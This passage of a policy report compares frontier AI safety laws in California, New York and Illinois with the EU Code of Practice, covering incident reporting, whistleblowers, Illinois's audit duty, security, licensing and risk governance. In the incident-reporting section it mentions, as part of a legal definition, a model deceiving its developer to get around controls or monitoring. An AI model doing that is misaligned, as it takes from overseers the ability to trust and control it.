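In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours begin once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has happened. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. All three states shorten the limit to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Companies that sign the EU Code report to the European Commission's AI Office. They have two days after a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days after a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

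The state laws define an incident narrowly. A developer has to report the theft of a frontier model's parameters, or a loss of control over a model, only if it results in death or injury. The only kind of incident that counts without any harm is a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The laws therefore don't cover most near misses, although several experts in the 2024 survey stressed that near misses should count. The reports go only to governments, whereas the statement in the 2023 survey was that labs should also report to each other. Other developers may eventually learn from the anonymized yearly summaries that officials will produce, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

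### Whistleblower protection

California and Illinois forbid developers from punishing employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and share the reports with directors every quarter. If a California employee shows in court that a report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee anyway.

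These rules protect only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another team who notices a danger has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Illinois has amended its general law to cover good-faith reports of violations of the new act, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). New York's RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers.

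Employees may not feel free to use a written policy. The Future of Life Institute considers Meta's policy reasonable but thinks the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. In its index, the institute also urges Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek to establish and publicise a policy.

### How Illinois made outside audits a legal duty

The 2023 survey's statement on model audits did not specify who the auditor is, how often audits happen or what the auditor may see, so Illinois's legislators had to decide all three.

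The audit rules in Illinois's 2026 act started from a simpler bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, which Representative Daniel Didech introduced in February 2025. It would have required developers to have a "reputable third-party auditor" check every year whether they had followed their own safety protocols. Didech later sponsored the 2026 act in the House. Amendments to that act clarified the auditor's qualifications, the contents of the audit and the protection of company secrets. According to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, the amendments addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, a group called Secure AI and the state's emergency management agency.

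The Illinois Senate passed the bill 52 to 5, and the House passed it 110 to 0. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that this made Illinois the first state to require such audits.

| Question | Rule in Illinois |
|---|---|
| Who audits? | A competent third party with experience of employing or hiring experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. |
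| How often? | Every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after a company first counts as a large developer, if that is later. |
| What does the auditor check? | Whether the company has substantially complied with the act's rules on frameworks and transparency, and how its internal controls work. |
| With what access? | All materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. The company may insist that auditors work on its premises and may restrict notes and copies. |
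| Who sees the results? | Within 30 days, the company publishes a summary and a redacted report, and sends the redacted report to the state. |

The Illinois audit covers a company's compliance, not its models. The auditor doesn't have to test anything and can't block a release. A company could release a model in February and have its audit the following January. The Illinois audit therefore resembles the 2023 survey's statement on third-party audits of a lab's governance, which had less support than model audits, so the 98% support for model audits isn't evidence of support for the Illinois law.

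The law obliges companies to follow their own frameworks, so if a framework promises tests for dangerous capabilities, the auditor should find out whether the company ran them. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. But a company with a vague framework will pass more easily than one that made precise promises.

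The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". These exist for company accounts, but experts in the 2024 survey complained that there were no standard methods for evaluating AI models. The developer chooses its own auditor, who doesn't need accreditation, although respondents to the thresholds survey clearly preferred accredited auditors.

The EU Code comes closer to the model audit that the 2023 experts endorsed, because signatories must have independent outsiders evaluate their models. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a company is exempt if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code, or that it couldn't find a qualified evaluator. The second exemption could matter a great deal while qualified evaluators are scarce.

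California and New York require a company only to describe its approach to using third parties. Some companies voluntarily do more. The *AI Safety Index* credits Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits and OpenAI with strong external testing, but reports that companies' frameworks sometimes lack "genuinely independent audits".

### Information security

All three state laws require a company's framework to cover how it protects unreleased models from theft and tampering. They don't set a minimum standard, so each company decides how strong an attacker to defend against. Companies that sign the EU Code accept a more definite duty to maintain strong digital and physical protections until they release the model publicly or retire it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

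Most respondents to the 2023 survey wanted labs to eventually match the security of intelligence agencies, but none of the state laws requires anything close to that. Anthropic strengthened its security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, mainly to stop attackers who don't work for a government.

### Licences, approval and liability

New York and Illinois bar large developers from building, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid a fee. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. This falls short of licensing because the statement contains only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the state doesn't assess the model. Officials will know which companies are building frontier models, which was one of Muehlhauser's aims for licensing, but the filings give them no control over how far the models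 spread.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). The final text has no such ban. Under the EU Code, a company gives the AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before putting it on the market, but doesn't have to wait for permission.

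Members of the US Congress have proposed stricter rules. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, describes three proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a federal regulator, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable to third parties for their models' unintended actions. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is milder because it sets no binding federal safety standards for developers.

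The states have done little on liability. The New York and Illinois acts create no right for private citizens to sue over violations, and in California only the attorney general can seek the fines. People harmed by an AI system can still sue under ordinary liability law.

### Board risk committees, chief risk officers and internal audit

In 2023, Schuett and colleagues found no public evidence of these three structures at any AGI lab. The gap has since narrowed, but mostly through bodies with more limited responsibilities.

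In September 2024, OpenAI gave its board's safety and security committee the authority to delay releases. Anthropic has a "responsible scaling officer" who oversees its safety framework, a narrower role than that of a chief risk officer, who would normally deal with every kind of risk to and from the company. The *AI Safety Index* recommends that Google DeepMind appoint an executive risk officer and arrange independent audits, and finds it unclear which internal body could halt a deployment against the wishes of the company's leaders. It also recommends that OpenAI end its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group.

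State laws require a framework to describe "internal governance practices" but don't require a risk committee, a chief risk officer or a head of internal audit. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is more specific and asks companies to assign responsibility for overseeing, managing, monitoring and checking systemic risks. It gives all three as examples of who could do this, so signatories can choose other arrangements.

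These structures had middling scores in the 2023 survey, well below third-party model audits and dangerous capability evaluations. They may be in the Code because Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair of the group that drafted its governance rules, had co-written the survey. But banks and other large companies also commonly use them, so the drafters could easily have taken them from there.

### Did the lists influence the laws?

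None of the three state laws mentions any of the consensus lists. California's law, SB 53, cites an expert report by a working group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened after vetoing a stricter bill in 2024. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 53 "seeks to implement the report's recommendations". Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of that report, had also co-written the 2024 survey. As with Anderljung, this overlap in people doesn't show that the survey had any effect.

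The influence of companies' existing practice on legislation is better documented. California's legislators wrote that the major developers had already established published frameworks as "an industry best practice", but that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail. This fits the 2023 paper's account of how a safety measure becomes law, except that California didn't need technical standards first.

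The three state laws also build on one another. City & State New York (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul had the RAISE Act rewritten on the basis of California's law, starting from a proposal that copied it almost word for word. According to the same article, California's law had changed significantly at the request of powerful AI developers. Illinois then reused most of the definitions and the framework's ten subjects, and added the audit.

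The lists could still affect how companies apply these laws. Each law requires companies to explain in their frameworks how they incorporate industry-consensus best practices, but none defines that term. An auditor in Illinois who has to judge such an explanation in 2028 might look for a published list of practices with broad support. It is doubtful that a survey of mostly academics and nonprofit staff, such as the one from 2024, would count as industry consensus. The 2023 survey is somewhat more likely to count, because about half its respondents were from AGI labs.
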